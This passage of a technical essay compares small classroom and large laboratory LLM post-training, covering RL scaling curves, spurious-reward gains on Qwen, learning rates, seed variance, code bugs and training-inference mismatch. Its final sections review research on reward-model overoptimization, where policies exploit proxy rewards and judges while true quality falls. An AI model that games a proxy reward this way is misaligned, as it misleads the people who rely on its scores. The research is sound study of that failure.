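*R*(*C*) is the share of validation problems the model solves after using compute *C*. It starts at *R*₀ and approaches a ceiling *A*. The curve completes half of its total rise at *C*_mid, and *B* sets how steep it is.

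Suppose two invented recipes start at 0.30 and both have a *B* of 1. One has a ceiling of 0.50 and a *C*_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the other has a ceiling of 0.61 and a *C*_mid of 3,000. After 200 GPU-hours, roughly a course budget, the lower-ceiling recipe leads 0.333 to 0.319. The higher-ceiling recipe overtakes it at about 2,600 GPU-hours and leads 0.538 to 0.482 by 10,000.

Khatri and colleagues found two common settings for which the ranking reversed during training. Small batches looked better early on, but larger ones reached a higher ceiling. Allowing responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but gave better results in the end. Students using classroom GPUs often have to choose small batches and short responses anyway, and their measurements would seem to confirm that these settings are better.

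Two variants of GRPO did well in the large runs and badly in the small ones. GSPO uses one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. CISPO caps the weight of each token's ratio but still trains on every token. Khatri and colleagues found that both had a much higher performance ceiling than DAPO, a popular version of GRPO, and they chose CISPO for their run of 100,000 GPU-hours. In Li's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters, GSPO scored 39.6%, below the token-level version's 58.0%, and CISPO scored 5.2%, below the untrained model's 31.2%.

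Model size is probably not the main reason for Li's CISPO result. Li's implementation clipped between 73% and 85% of the ratios, which suggests that its settings were unsuitable or that it differed from other implementations. A student who got the same result would still have reason to reject a method that works well in long runs.

Many other choices affected how fast the model learned much more than its performance ceiling. New York University's students compare GRPO with and without division by the group's standard deviation. Khatri and colleagues tested both versions and a third that divides by the whole batch's standard deviation, and all three gave similar results. If one version clearly wins in a student's short runs, chance is a likely explanation.

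The effect of a choice can also depend on the rest of the recipe. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the team's early recipe. In the finished recipe, it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model.

Students can't normally fit these curves themselves. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only late in training, which most projects with limited compute can't reach. Before then, a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no plateau, fits about as well. New York University's suggested run stops at 200 steps, which is shorter than the early phase of about 1,000 steps that Khatri and colleagues usually leave out of their fits.

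### Gains that come from pretraining

Nearly all the classroom projects use Qwen models, which can improve even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

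Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from spurious rewards to GRPO's clipping. If clipping limits the change in a token's probability to 20% of its old value, a token at 0.5 can rise by 0.1 in one update, while a token at 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. Clipping can therefore strengthen habits the model already has, whatever the reward. Qwen2.5-Math has a useful habit of reasoning by writing code that it never runs, and the share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards.

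Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination instead. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem. When they trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards gave steady gains.

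The starting score was probably too low as well. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several reinforcement-learning papers with official or standardized results and found that many were too low. For this experiment, Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, gives 49.4% as the reported baseline and 64.3% as a better estimate. If that estimate is right, the gain from random rewards shrinks to about 6.5 points and the gain from correct ones to about 14. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template lowers the base model's score, which is one likely cause of the low baseline, and that much of the apparent learning is the model adapting to the template.

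However, contamination and code can't explain every gain from spurious rewards. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, even though it almost never reasoned in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that clipping passes on useful information, and argues that under random rewards clipping mainly changes how varied the model's responses are.

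Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the most informative reply in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, because they varied only how much pretraining the same model had received. They trained checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on synthetic arithmetic problems. Early checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but hardly at all with random ones. Once the final phase of pretraining had begun, which used higher-quality and more task-focused data, some runs with random rewards also made large gains.

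Two neighbouring checkpoints also received the same responses and the same random rewards, so only the starting model differed. One came from the end of ordinary pretraining, and the other had seen 5 billion more tokens from the final phase. When both were trained on responses written by the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7. The later checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5% to 57.0%.

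These averages suggest how Mao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues could both be right. Random rewards produce some large gains on new problems, but not reliably. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, leaves the cause open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

Most of this evidence comes from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a half-billion-parameter Qwen may behave differently. CS224R students use RLOO, which has no clipping, so the explanation based on clipping wouldn't apply. Memorized answers are also unlikely on Countdown problems with random numbers. But a low baseline or an unfamiliar answer format can inflate gains in any project, and a student who compares only scores before and after training can't tell how much of the improvement depended on a correct reward. A ranking of methods on Qwen also might not hold for Llama, because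 it may depend on how well each method brings out habits that Llama doesn't have.

Starting accuracy is also a poor guide to what training will achieve. Mao and colleagues tested two OLMo 2 checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems. With the same correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other.

### When cheap test runs work

Laboratories can't try every option at full size, so they too rely on smaller runs. Lambert and colleagues did most of their preference-data tests at 8 billion parameters, then changed the winning recipe for the 70-billion-parameter model. They dropped 19,890 persona prompts from the data, added 82,783 prompts from WildChat, lowered the learning rate and quadrupled the batch size. At 405 billion parameters they had too little computing power to retune, and DPO lowered the MATH score, which it had raised at both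 smaller sizes.

Predictions from small runs work best when they extend a measured curve by a modest amount. Khatri and colleagues tested variants of their recipe in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, fitted a curve to the first half of each run and checked it against the second half. When they repeated one run three times, its estimated ceiling varied by up to 0.015, so they treated ceilings less than 0.02 apart as ties. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that extrapolating to twice the compute is reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning.

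The prediction also depends on the form of the curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the first half of their longest run, and it put the ceiling at 0.645, close to where the run levelled off. An ordinary power law fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

Some regularities also hold across model sizes. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, the quality of each method depended on the ratio of the learning rate to β in nearly the same way at 3 and 8 billion parameters, so tuning that ratio on the smaller model would have narrowed the search on the larger one. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* reports that larger Qwen models learn more from the same data and compute, although the advantage levels off with size. This finding helps a laboratory predict how well one method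 will work on a larger model, but it is of little use for predicting which of two methods will work better.

A small run is therefore most useful for ruling out bad options and narrowing the range of settings. It needs to start from a model that can already do some of the task, and to use the same task and grading as the final run. When the remaining candidates perform similarly, the laboratory still has to compare them on the model it intends to release.

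## Does training instability look the same at both scales?

Methods can be compared only if their training runs work, and some don't. A run is unstable if its loss or reward suddenly gets much worse, or if the result changes a lot after a change that should hardly matter, such as a new random seed. This can happen because the optimizer takes steps that are too large or noisy, the code contains an error, or the machines fail or fall out of sync. A student using a single GPU mostly has to worry about the optimization and the code. A large run can have all of these problems at once, and it can be hard to tell which one is responsible.

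### Learning rates and batch sizes

The CS224R student who worked alone used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and updated the model after every four examples. SFT for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 uses the same learning rate but averages the gradient over 128 examples. Its DPO stage uses a tenth of that rate and a batch of 32. The random part of a gradient shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so it is 2.8 times as large with 4 examples as with 32, and 5.7 times as large as with 128. Combining a small batch with a high learning rate makes the model take large steps in partly random directions. A student whose DPO run becomes unstable under these conditions may blame the loss function instead of these settings.

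Tülu 3's settings suggest that larger models need lower learning rates, but Olmo 3's do not.

| Stage | Smaller model: rate, batch | Larger model: rate, batch |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT (8B, 70B) | 5 × 10⁻⁶, 128 examples | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 128 examples |
| Tülu 3 DPO (8B, 70B) | 5 × 10⁻⁷, 32 pairs | 2 × 10⁻⁷, 128 pairs |
| Tülu 3 RLVR (8B, 70B) | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 224 responses | 1 × 10⁻⁷, 640 responses |
| Olmo 3 Think SFT (7B, 32B) | 5 × 10⁻⁵, 1 million tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁴ (two models averaged), 4 million tokens |
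| Olmo 3 Think DPO (7B, 32B) | 8 × 10⁻⁸, 128 pairs | 7 × 10⁻⁸, 128 pairs |
| Olmo 3 Think reinforcement learning (7B, 32B) | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 512 responses | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 1,024 responses |

Lambert and colleagues lowered the DPO learning rate at 70 billion parameters, partly because this was common practice for SFT on larger models. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute doubled the learning rate for reinforcement learning on the larger model, but it also doubled the batch size, which reduces noise. The learning rate varied far more with the type of model than with its size. DPO for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, more than 12 times the rate for the Think model of the same size, although the loss, β and batch size were the same. A student therefore can't use a simple rule to work out the learning rate for a larger model from one that works on a small model.

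A learning rate that is too high can make a large model drift very quickly from its starting point. Lambert and colleagues first tried a higher learning rate for RLVR on the 70-billion-parameter model, but the KL divergence could explode early in training, and the average score fell noticeably. In the final run, which used a lower rate, the KL divergence stayed well below 1. (At a KL divergence of 1, the trained model's responses are typically about 2.7 times as likely under the trained model as under the starting one.) They think the lower rate probably explains this, but the run also had a stronger KL penalty than the 8-billion-parameter one. A student can see the same kind of rapid growth in KL divergence on one GPU by raising the learning rate or removing the penalty.

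Reinforcement learning has another source of noise, and small exercises exaggerate it. GRPO can learn from a prompt only if some responses succeed and others fail, so the useful part of a batch can be much smaller than the whole. Suppose a model in New York University's run, with two prompts per step and eight responses to each, solves each prompt 5% of the time and only correct answers earn a reward. All eight responses to a prompt would fail 66% of the time, so in 44% of steps the model would learn nothing from either prompt.

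The Allen Institute avoids this by drawing new prompts until it has a full batch of useful ones, which made training significantly more stable according to *Olmo 3*. It also tried excluding responses that hit the length limit from the loss, but this made the batch size vary from step to step, and training became less stable. Both problems come from how the batch is built, so a student could see them in a model of any size.

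### What a few seeds can show

The five SFT runs at 8 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 0.13 points, and the three at 70 billion had one of 1.33. Even these few runs suggest that the difference is real. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.08 to 0.4 points at 8 billion and 0.7 to 8 points at 70 billion. The second interval is too wide to treat 1.33 as the typical seed variation for a 70-billion-parameter model, and one low score, 70.0, accounts for much of the spread. One recipe and two sizes are also too few to tell whether seed variation generally grows with size.

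Lambert and colleagues released the best of their three 70-billion-parameter runs, which scored 1.1 points above the average of the three. Picking the best run is sensible, but it gives the recipe an advantage over any method run only once. They also tried averaging the weights of models trained with different seeds. The best averaged model scored 0.1 points above the best single run at 8 billion parameters and 0.1 points below it at 70 billion, so they kept the single runs.

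The spread between SFT seeds at 70 billion parameters also makes the DPO learning-rate results less certain. Lowering the rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ moved the two data mixtures' scores by 1.6 and 3.2 points and reversed their order. Lowering it further, to 1 × 10⁻⁷, left the earlier mixture's score almost unchanged. If DPO varied between seeds as much as SFT did, two single runs would have to differ by about 3.8 points to reach two standard errors, and neither change was that large. DPO may well vary less, since all these runs started from the same SFT model, but Lambert and colleagues report no repeated DPO runs. The best learning rate may depend on the data, as the results suggest, or the reversal may be partly due to chance.

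Students can't assume that their own runs vary as little as the 8-billion-parameter ones, which used large batches and were scored by averaging 12 benchmarks. They can only find out by repeating a run, which is much easier for a student than for a laboratory.

### Errors in the code

The loss-averaging error that Lambert and colleagues found in a popular library can appear at any scale. Take two answers with *n*₁ and *n*₂ tokens and total losses ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. When the code processes them together, the loss is

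$$L = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

If gradient accumulation handles them separately and then averages, it is

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\ell_1}{n_1} + \frac{\ell_2}{n_2}\right)$$

Suppose the 100-token and 900-token answers from the earlier example have average losses per token of 2.0 and 0.5. Their total losses are then 200 and 450. The first formula gives 650/1000, or 0.65, and the second gives 1.25. Both are plausible values for a language model, and both will fall during training, so a single loss curve does not reveal the mistake.

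Lambert and colleagues noticed the problem because models trained with their own code did worse than models trained in other settings, such as on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A student with one GPU can make the error through gradient accumulation, which small GPUs often require. Averaging across GPUs causes the same error, so a large run can make it in two places. The usual fix is to sum the losses, but this makes the loss larger, so the learning rate also needs adjusting.

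How the loss is averaged can also be a deliberate choice. GRPO originally averaged the loss within each response before averaging over responses, so a token in a short response counts more than one in a long response. Olmo 3 divides by the total number of tokens in the batch to avoid this length bias. Two students whose code differs only in this step could get different results while believing they ran the same algorithm.

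Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can cause a different error. PPO calculates each token's probability once when the model writes a response and again when the model trains on that response. Before the first update, the ratio of the two should be 1. If dropout is on, the two calculations switch off different parts of the network, so the probabilities differ. In the worst case, PPO clips every ratio and the model gets no gradient. Lambert and colleagues therefore turn dropout off.

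Large runs also need more changes to the code, and each change can introduce an error. To save memory when running DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model, Lambert and colleagues calculated the reference model's log-probabilities in advance and processed the chosen and rejected responses separately. They then checked that the training losses were nearly identical to those from the usual method. A student who runs out of memory could use the same two changes and would also benefit from checking them.

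### Failures that need many machines

Training the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3 took 256 GPUs working in parallel. The GPUs had to exchange data constantly, and the run could stop if one didn't respond in time. Lambert and colleagues occasionally ran into these timeouts, especially during reinforcement learning, and had to monitor the run closely and step in. Hardware failures also forced them to restart fairly often.

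A training run on more GPUs is more likely to be interrupted, because one broken GPU can stop all the others. If each GPU had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day (an invented figure), a student with one GPU would almost certainly see no failure that day. With 256 GPUs, there would be a 23% chance of at least one failure, and with 1,024 GPUs the chance would be 64%.

These failures mainly caused delays. A full sweep of DPO learning rates for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think needed about 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable. *Olmo 3* reports that the first reinforcement-learning run took about five days, including at least one lost to stability problems.

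Large runs also have to keep their GPUs busy. Generating responses and training on them are separate jobs, and in reinforcement learning on long reasoning, generation takes much longer. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, 20 machines generated responses and 8 trained the model, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting. Stopping the generating machines for every update would slow the run further.

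The usual solution is asynchronous training, in which some GPUs keep generating responses while others update the model. Some responses therefore come from an older version of the model, which makes them slightly off-policy. Tülu 3 limits this by always training on the second-latest set of responses, which also makes runs easier to reproduce. The maximum lag was 1 in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think run and 8 in the 32-billion-parameter run.

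Newer versions of the Olmo 3 software replace the model's weights while it is still generating a response, so one response can begin with one version of the model and end with another. In a test on two machines, this change alone more than doubled the speed, from 1,358 to 2,949 tokens per second, and the Allen Institute reports no loss of accuracy. A student's program usually generates a batch of responses, trains on it and then generates the next, so it doesn't train on responses from an older version of the model unless the student reuses them.

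### Two probabilities for one token

Even when the weights are up to date, the two groups of GPUs may assign different probabilities to the same token. Large runs generate text with an inference engine such as vLLM, which is built for speed, and compute gradients with a separate training engine. The engines do the same mathematics in a different order, and the order can change the result because computers round after each operation. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice leaves 256, while adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258. A language model does billions of such operations for each token.

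Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but a few are large. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a paper on a multimodal model, reports tokens that the inference engine assigned a probability above 0.4 and the training engine assigned a probability as low as 0.01. The average difference for the other tokens in the same response was around 0.001. A few such tokens, or even one, often set off the collapse.

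A mismatch between the training and inference engines can destabilize the training of small models too. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares vLLM with a slower inference engine built to match the training engine bit for bit. Its main GRPO experiments trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one machine with eight GPUs. With the matching engine, the reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then collapsed to almost zero after about 1,665 steps. Experiments with other seeds and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model led to the same conclusion.

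A student whose program uses separate engines could therefore have this problem on a single GPU, but a 200-step run like New York University's would probably be too short to show the collapse. SFT and DPO on a fixed dataset don't have this problem because neither samples from the model during training.

Mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable than dense ones because a small rounding difference can send a token to different experts, and the difference then grows through the later layers. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the training and inference engines. It stayed close to zero in a dense model, as expected from ordinary rounding, but had many more extreme values in a mixture-of-experts model. This helps explain why token-by-token probability ratios have caused so much trouble in the largest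 models.

### Correcting the difference

Olmo 3's correction is truncated importance sampling, which Yao and colleagues proposed for this problem in 2025. It multiplies each token's loss by

$$w = \min\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{train}}}{p_{\text{infer}}},\ 2\right)$$

where the two probabilities come from the training and inference engines. For the extreme token in *LongCat-Next*, the weight is 0.01/0.4, or 0.025, so the token has almost no effect. If the probabilities were the other way round, the ratio would be 40, and one token could dominate the update. The cap reduces its weight to 2.

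Correcting with the full ratio would be unbiased but very noisy. Yu and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the gradient's variance for a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning. The bound was more than 20 times as high with the full correction as with none.

A fixed cap has a weakness of its own, because the same difference between engines affects uncertain tokens more. Yu and colleagues express the ratio as

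$$\frac{p_{\text{train}}}{p_{\text{infer}}} = p_{\text{train}} + (1 - p_{\text{train}})\, e^{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the difference between the engines in log-odds. If ε is 1, the ratio is about 2.5 for a token with a training probability of 0.1 but only 1.02 for one with a probability of 0.99. A cap of 2 changes only the first, though the engines differ equally on both. They propose a cap that gets tighter as the model becomes more certain. It had the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

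Other fixes reduce the difference at its source. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several, including using a different 16-bit format, computing the final layer in higher precision, and making the training engine send each token to the same experts as the inference engine did. The gain Khatri and colleagues got from a more precise final layer may have come partly from reducing this difference.

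Some runs do not collapse even without importance-sampling correction. The original 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think run trained for 1,400 steps without it, and the Allen Institute later repeated the run with newer software and got similar performance. The Olmo run updated the model once per batch, while the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 run that collapsed made four updates per batch. The two runs also used different models and data, so it is unclear why only one collapsed.

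In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the optimization is part of the problem. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the mismatch between the training and inference engines grew and validation accuracy collapsed at about the same time, around step 300. Most of the importance-sampling corrections they tried only delayed the collapse, and only the token-level truncated version prevented it. Lowering the learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch small for much longer, even though the engines were unchanged.

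If a collapse needs both rounding differences and an optimization that amplifies them, this result is consistent with the experiment on matching engines, where removing the rounding differences was enough to keep training stable. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* similarly distinguishes a numerical gap that stays roughly fixed from a part of the mismatch that changes as the model trains. So a student who fixes a collapse by lowering the learning rate has not shown that the learning rate was the only cause.

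### Which debugging habits carry over

The most useful habit is to check quantities whose correct values are known in advance. These checks are the same for a model of any size.

| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| DPO loss before the first update | 0.69 |
| Loss on one batch, processed whole and in pieces | The same, apart from rounding |
| PPO or GRPO ratio before the first update | 1 for every token |
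| Two runs with different seeds | Similar but not identical scores |
| Token probabilities from the inference and training engines | Close for every token, not just on average |

The seed check would have caught the bug that made Li's repeated 7-billion-parameter runs identical. The last check takes little extra work when a program already uses two engines and can reveal a problem long before the reward falls.

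Watching the KL divergence is less reliable. In the Qwen3 run that collapsed to zero, two common estimates of how far each update moved the model stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching response length, which in their runs grew from an average of about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, well before the collapse. They prove that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the length, so tripling the length raises this bound ninefold. They use the jump in length to decide how quickly to lower the learning rate, which stabilized training at 4 and 8 billion parameters. But longer responses can also mean that a model is reasoning better, so a jump in length is worth investigating but doesn't prove that something is wrong.

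The student who worked alone found that SFT tolerated poor settings best and policy-gradient methods tolerated them worst. Large runs partly support this order, since both the KL explosion and the worst communication problems in Tülu 3 came during reinforcement learning. But SFT was not especially predictable at 70 billion parameters, where changing the seed moved the average score by up to 2.6 points. Reinforcement learning is also fragile because of lost connections, stale responses and experts that differ between engines, which have little to do with the learning rate or the KL penalty. A student who has tuned those two settings on one GPU has had no practice with these problems.

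## Does overoptimization look the same at both scales?

A training run can be stable and still make the model worse. Overoptimization can't be seen in the reward curve, because the measured reward keeps rising. Detecting it requires a second measurement that isn't used in training. Ideally people would provide that measurement, but few students or laboratories can afford human evaluation of every checkpoint.

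### True quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a model in place of people. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then ran PPO against each proxy, without a KL penalty, and recorded the proxy and gold scores as the language model moved away from its starting point.

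The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The gold score closely followed this formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

*R* is the gain in gold score over the starting model, α sets how fast the gain comes, and β sets how fast it goes away again. (This β is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of a KL penalty.) The slope of the curve is α − β log *d* − β, which is zero when

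$$\log d = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1$$

If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak comes at log *d* = 1.5, or a KL of about 20. Lowering β to 0.35 moves the peak to a KL of about 41.

| KL from the starting model | Gain with β = 0.4 | Gain with β = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.52 | 1.61 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 2.13 |
| 41 | 1.65 | 2.24 |
| 80 | 1.11 | 2.09 |
| 148 | 0.01 | 1.53 |

A small change in β therefore doubles how far the model can safely move but raises the best attainable gain by only a quarter. The two columns are also hard to tell apart at low KL, so a student who stops at a KL of 1 cannot tell where the peak is.

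In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models had a lower β and almost the same α, so their peaks were higher and came later. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped a lot, whereas training on the same ones four times made no difference.

The size of the language model mattered much less. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a better gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

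These results suggest that a CS224R student in 2025 was unlikely to reach the peak. The student's reward model had 70 billion parameters, far more than any of the proxies, and the runs were short. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so if quality peaks at step 1,000 with a KL of 20, the KL at step 200 is about 0.8.

Picking the best of several responses moves the model even less. The KL for the best of *n* responses is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 0.8 for the best of five. Gao and colleagues needed 60,000 responses per prompt to reach a KL of 10. The formula they had chosen for this method using data up to 1,000 responses predicted the results up to 60,000 well.

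### How much optimization can the data support?

The 2022 law has no clean term for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model where true rewards follow a normal distribution, they prove that the gain can't exceed roughly

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

*K* is the KL budget, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and *p* is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The reasoning is that *M* comparisons can provide information about at most 2*M* responses, and the best of *N* random draws from a normal distribution beats the average by only about σ√(2 log *N*). Once *K* exceeds log(*pM*), the model moves further than the data can guide it.

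Extra data raises the limit on the gain surprisingly little, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of pairs. If *p* is 1, a student's 10,000 pairs support a KL of about 9, and the 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 support about 12.5. With 27 times as many pairs, the limit rises by 17%. The absolute numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows *p* for a real dataset and Tülu 3 used its pairs for DPO.

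Aouad and colleagues also tested the formula on real text. A 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model supplied the true rewards and up to 300,000 comparisons. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters served as proxies. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation, but they optimized by selecting or reweighting a fixed model's responses instead of running reinforcement learning. Their result supports the rising part of the 2022 curve and explains why it has to level off, but it doesn't explain how far quality falls afterwards.

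The 2022 law also suggests why companies collect new preference data in rounds. If a fresh reward model replaces the old one *k* times at equal distances, and α and β stay the same, the formula gains an extra term, β*d* log *k*. The peak is then *k* times as high and occurs at *k* times the distance. The peak can't keep growing this way for long, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. A student who trains against one frozen reward model misses the predicted gain from replacing it.

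### DPO overoptimizes too

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO overoptimizes even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. For each method they tried seven values of β, the setting that controls how far the model moves. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

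With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. The 2022 formula fitted these curves well, but a quadratic in *d* fitted them about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. At 6.9 billion parameters, most of the runs with a loose constraint did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. A student who evaluates DPO only at the end of the pass could report a poor result without knowing that an earlier checkpoint was much better.

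This would not show up in the training loss. Rafailov and colleagues found that the win rate had little or no relationship with either the DPO loss or how well the model separated chosen from rejected responses. Falling probabilities for the chosen responses were not a reliable warning either, because the win rate at first improved as they fell.

This happens because preference pairs cover only a tiny share of possible responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the dataset contains one pair preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B have the same log-ratio. If the reference model gave all three the same probability, the trained model can minimize the loss by giving A and B equal probability, even if it puts almost all the probability on C, which nobody rated. Real data contain fewer outright contradictions, but far more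 unrated responses.

The 1-billion-parameter model fared worst. Under the same settings, it moved further from its starting point than the larger models, and its quality began to fall almost immediately. In DPO the language model also serves as its own reward model, and reward-model size mattered a great deal in the 2022 experiments, so this result may not conflict with the finding that language-model size hardly matters. The smaller models also relied more on length, which is easy to learn but often a poor guide to quality. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization.

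A small DPO run may exaggerate overoptimization, while a short reinforcement-learning run against a huge reward model may hide it. A current student may see less of it than the Pythia results suggest, because Qwen2.5-0.5B is a newer model and the CS224R default project has moved from DPO to IPO. In those results, IPO overoptimized less than the other methods, and hardly at all at 6.9 billion parameters.

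### Newer tests disagree about model size

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) used the same three Pythia sizes but a different objective, which rewards varied output instead of closeness to the starting model. It reports that KL rose steadily at 1 and 6.9 billion parameters without an immediate collapse. At 2.8 billion, similar KL values came with severe overoptimization, even at low learning rates. A KL value that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another, and overoptimization can be worst at the middle size.

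The widest recent test is in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). They used online DPO to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters chose between fresh pairs of stories. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. The gold standard was a separate 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes.

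With reasoning judges, larger language models reached their best gold rating sooner. The 8-billion-parameter model peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end, around step 460. A student training a small model for the same number of steps would see no decline. But a larger model may cover more KL distance per step, so this result doesn't contradict the 2022 finding.

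| Study | Method | Effect of a larger language model |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | PPO, 1.2 and 6 billion | Peak at almost the same KL |
| Rafailov and colleagues | DPO, IPO and SLiC, 1 to 6.9 billion | Less overoptimization |
| *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* | Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, 1 to 6.9 billion | Worst at 2.8 billion |
| Raychev and colleagues | Online DPO with reasoning judges, 0.6 to 8 billion | Peak after fewer steps |

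The rise and fall appears in every study, but its timing depends on the method, the reward and the model. No study here shows how to convert a safe KL for a half-billion-parameter model into one for a 70-billion-parameter model.

Raychev and colleagues also found that a more accurate judge can produce a worse model. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories, but models trained with verdict-only judges reached the better peak in seven of eight comparisons. Similarly, a checkpoint of one judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better model than a later checkpoint with 82.3%. Accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't measure how a judge handles the unusual responses that training leads to.

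The declines could be large. With a trained 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold rating of a language model of the same size rose to 803 and then fell to 501. With an untrained version of that judge, the final rating was 542. Online DPO supplied fresh responses throughout, so fresh responses alone don't prevent overoptimization if the judge stays fixed.

In the DPO experiment, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 loosened the constraint and raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122. The KL at those peaks was roughly 0.06 and 0.9, so even the loosest run may not have gone far enough to show a decline. The result could mislead students into thinking that a loose constraint is simply better, and those who vary β in a short run are likely to draw the same conclusion.

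The gold model may itself be unreliable. In one setting, 94% of the highest-rated stories from training with a verdict-only judge opened with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, much larger Qwen3 model to compare stories from the two kinds of training, it chose the story from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The ranking of judges is therefore much less certain than the gap between a judge's accuracy and its usefulness in training.

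### When a program gives the reward

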